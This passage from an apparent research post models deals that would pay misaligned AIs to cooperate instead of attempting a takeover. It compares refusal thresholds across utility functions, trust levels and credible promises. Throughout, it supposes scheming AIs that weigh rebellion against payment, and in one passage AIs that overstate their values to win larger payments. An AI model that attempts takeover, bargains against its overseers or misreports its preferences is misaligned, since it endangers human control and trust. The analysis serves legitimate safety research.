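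A larger offer would raise the threshold only slightly. If humans set aside a tenth of all resources rather than a millionth, each AI would receive 100,000 times as much, but the threshold at s = 1 would rise from 36% to about 41%. Raising trust from 0.5 to 0.6 instead would bring it to 43%.

It isn't clear how much humans could increase that trust. Finnveden thinks an AI content with a millionth of the universe might get it without any promise, since some people would want to reward an AI that had helped. If one person in a thousand gave it a thousandth of their resources, that would be enough. He guesses that a strong promise might raise such an AI's chance of getting that share by about ten percentage points.

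The figures also depend on where the logarithmic scale begins. If the AI cared about nothing smaller than 10³⁰ lives' worth of resources, the offer would be worth 9 units and the universe 24. The threshold would then be about 19%, or 20% if the AI expected to get a hundredth of the universe.

### When a few hundred dollars is almost enough

*Risk-Averse AIs* recommends training AIs towards a utility function with a ceiling. Its main example is

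u(w) = 1 − e^(−0.01w)

where w is the AI's wealth in dollars. Wealth of $100 gives the AI a utility of 0.63, $1,000 gives it 0.99995, and no amount can give it more than 1. A takeover that brought this AI a billionth of the endowment would be worth practically as much to it as one that brought everything, so none of the losses considered so far would noticeably change its price.

In the paper's example, the AI has a 50% chance of a successful rebellion and a 51% chance of being paid if it cooperates. It prefers to cooperate when

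0.51 × (1 − e^(−0.01x)) > 0.5

where x is now in dollars. An offer of about $394 is enough. If the AI discounts future payments at 10% a year, that is a wage of about 10 cents a day. For the safety work that a linear AI would do only for almost 2% of the universe, this one would want $1.99.

The AI can still be affordable if its utility has a much higher ceiling. *Risk-Averse AIs* also considers an AI whose utility levels off 10,000 times more slowly. Its utility is nearly linear over everyday gambles, so it is roughly indifferent between $1,000 for certain and an even chance of $2,001. In the same choice between rebellion and payment, it would require about $3.94 million, or some $1,000 a day.

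A bounded AI will accept a small offer only if it thinks humans are more likely to deliver than its takeover is to succeed. If it gives itself a 50% chance of success and humans a 40% chance of delivering, no offer is large enough, however little of the universe it would capture. A linear AI with the same probabilities and a captured share of 0.171 would accept anything above about 21% of the endowment. A small captured share can therefore make up for low trust in humans only if the AI is linear.

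It is uncertain whether developers could give an AI such preferences. *Risk-Averse AIs* reports that in initial experiments on language models, risk aversion learned at low stakes carried over substantially, though imperfectly, to astronomically high ones. The experiments did not include real opportunities to take over the world, which nobody can safely test.

### When a tenth of the universe is enough

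Finnveden also considers AIs that want more resources until they control a moderately large fraction of the universe and care much less about anything beyond that. For example, an AI's satisfaction might rise steadily until it controls a tenth of the reachable universe, then stop rising. If complete satisfaction is worth 1 and getting nothing is worth 0, a guaranteed 20% is worth 1 to this AI, and a 20% chance of everything is worth 0.2. The average share is the same in both cases, but the AI values the guarantee five times as highly.

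The average share alone therefore doesn't determine which offers this AI would accept. Suppose humans offer it 5% of the endowment and its trust is 0.5. That share would half satisfy it, so the offer is worth 0.5 × 0.5 = 0.25. If winning would guarantee it 20%, its refusal threshold is 25%. If winning would instead give it a 20% chance of everything and otherwise nothing, it would accept the offer even if it were sure to win.

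Victory would not always satisfy the AI completely, even though the four scenarios used earlier gave an average share of 45%. In Scenarios C and D it ends up with far less than a tenth, and its average satisfaction across all four is about 0.73.

A smaller share lowers the AI's price for cooperating only if the share is below the cap. The price doesn't change if the AI's guaranteed winnings fall from the whole endowment to a fifth of it, but it halves if they fall from a tenth to a twentieth, as it would for a linear AI.

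An AI may also have mixed preferences. In another of Finnveden's examples, half of an AI's utility is easy to satisfy and the other half rises linearly with its share of the universe. Capturing a share s is worth 0.5 + 0.5s to this AI, and a tiny payment is worth about 0.5. If trust is 0.5 and the AI expects to capture everything, the refusal threshold for the tiny payment is 25%. If it expects a share of only 0.171, the threshold rises to 0.25/0.5855, or about 43%, so a smaller expected share has a strong effect even when the offer is small.

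The table shows how all five kinds of AI would respond to an offer of a millionth of the endowment, with trust at 0.5 and the share after victory guaranteed.

| The AI's preferences | Threshold at s = 1 | Threshold at s = 0.171 |
|---|---|---|
| Linear | 0.00005% | 0.0003% |
| Logarithmic, starting at one life | 44% | 45% |
| Capped at a tenth of the endowment | 0.0005% | 0.0005% |
| Bounded, nearly satisfied by $1,000 | 50% | 50% |
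| Half easily satisfied, half linear | 25% | 43% |

### Who could promise a tenth of the universe?

A linear AI with a serious chance of taking over would want a large fraction of the endowment in exchange for cooperating, and nobody alive today owns that much. Future generations might gladly give up a tenth of their resources to avoid a takeover, but they can't negotiate, and people alive today have no clear way to bind them to a deal. Many people alive today may also think a takeover is too unlikely to justify giving up resources to prevent it.

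The company that built the AI is probably best placed to negotiate with it. The company can offer money, computing power or a promise to preserve the AI's weights, and it can stop others from making offers. But it has no authority to commit a government, let alone to promise a tenth of the galaxies. A government could bind more people, but it might object to a private company negotiating with a system known to be misaligned. An outside research group has even less to offer than the company, though the AI might trust it more in one respect, because it has less power to plant false beliefs in the AI or shut it down.

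Finnveden considers a company that pledges 10% of its equity to AIs, and very roughly estimates that this would lower the risk of takeover by about 0.14 percentage points. If the company would eventually own 5% of humanity's future and gave the whole pledge to one linear AI, that AI would be promised 0.5% of that future. With trust at 0.5 and no losses to aliens, its refusal threshold would be 0.25% if it expected everything from a takeover, and about 1.5% if it expected a 0.171 share. An early schemer with a 1% chance of success might therefore accept the pledge only if it expected the smaller share.

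Distrust on both sides can rule out a deal that would benefit both. Suppose a linear AI has a 30% chance of taking over everything, and humans would give up at most 40% of the endowment to be sure it didn't try. With full trust, any offer between 30% and 40% would work. If each side thinks there is only a 50% chance that the other will keep its word, the AI wants at least 60% and humans will offer no more than 20%. If the AI expected to hold only 17.1% of the endowment after a successful takeover (s = 0.171), it would want only about 10%, which is less than the 20% humans would offer, so a deal would be possible again.

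*Risk-Averse AIs* lists ways to make promises more credible. Individuals could make personal promises, companies could adopt honesty policies or set up teams to pay AIs, and a charitable trust could have a legal duty to meet AIs' reasonable requests. Governments could let AIs own property and sign contracts. Companies could also build a long record of paying small sums, but this would be weaker evidence that humans would keep a promise of galaxies, because the temptation to break a promise grows with its size. An AI without legal rights might also fear that humans would take back what it had received. Payments that it can check and spend at once avoid much of this problem, but they are too small to satisfy an ambitious linear AI.

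A commenter on Redwood Research's proposal suggested basing the payment on the AI's values and paying far more to AIs that value resources linearly. Humans would then avoid offering a tenth of the universe to an AI that would accept $394. But every AI would have a reason to claim its values were linear, so humans would have to hold back most of the payment until they could check the claim. The scheme would also reward the greediest AIs, and Finnveden warns that paying AIs according to their preferences could lead some to make their own goals more demanding.

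The pace of AI progress limits how much this can help. If the most that humans can credibly promise one linear AI is 1% of the endowment, and its trust in that promise is 0.5, they can deter it from attempting a takeover while its chance of success is below 0.5% at s = 1, or below about 2.9% at s = 0.171. If AIs become more powerful gradually, the smaller share gives humans more time to make a deal. If a single improvement raises an AI's chance from 0.1% to 50%, it passes both thresholds at once, and humans gain no extra time.
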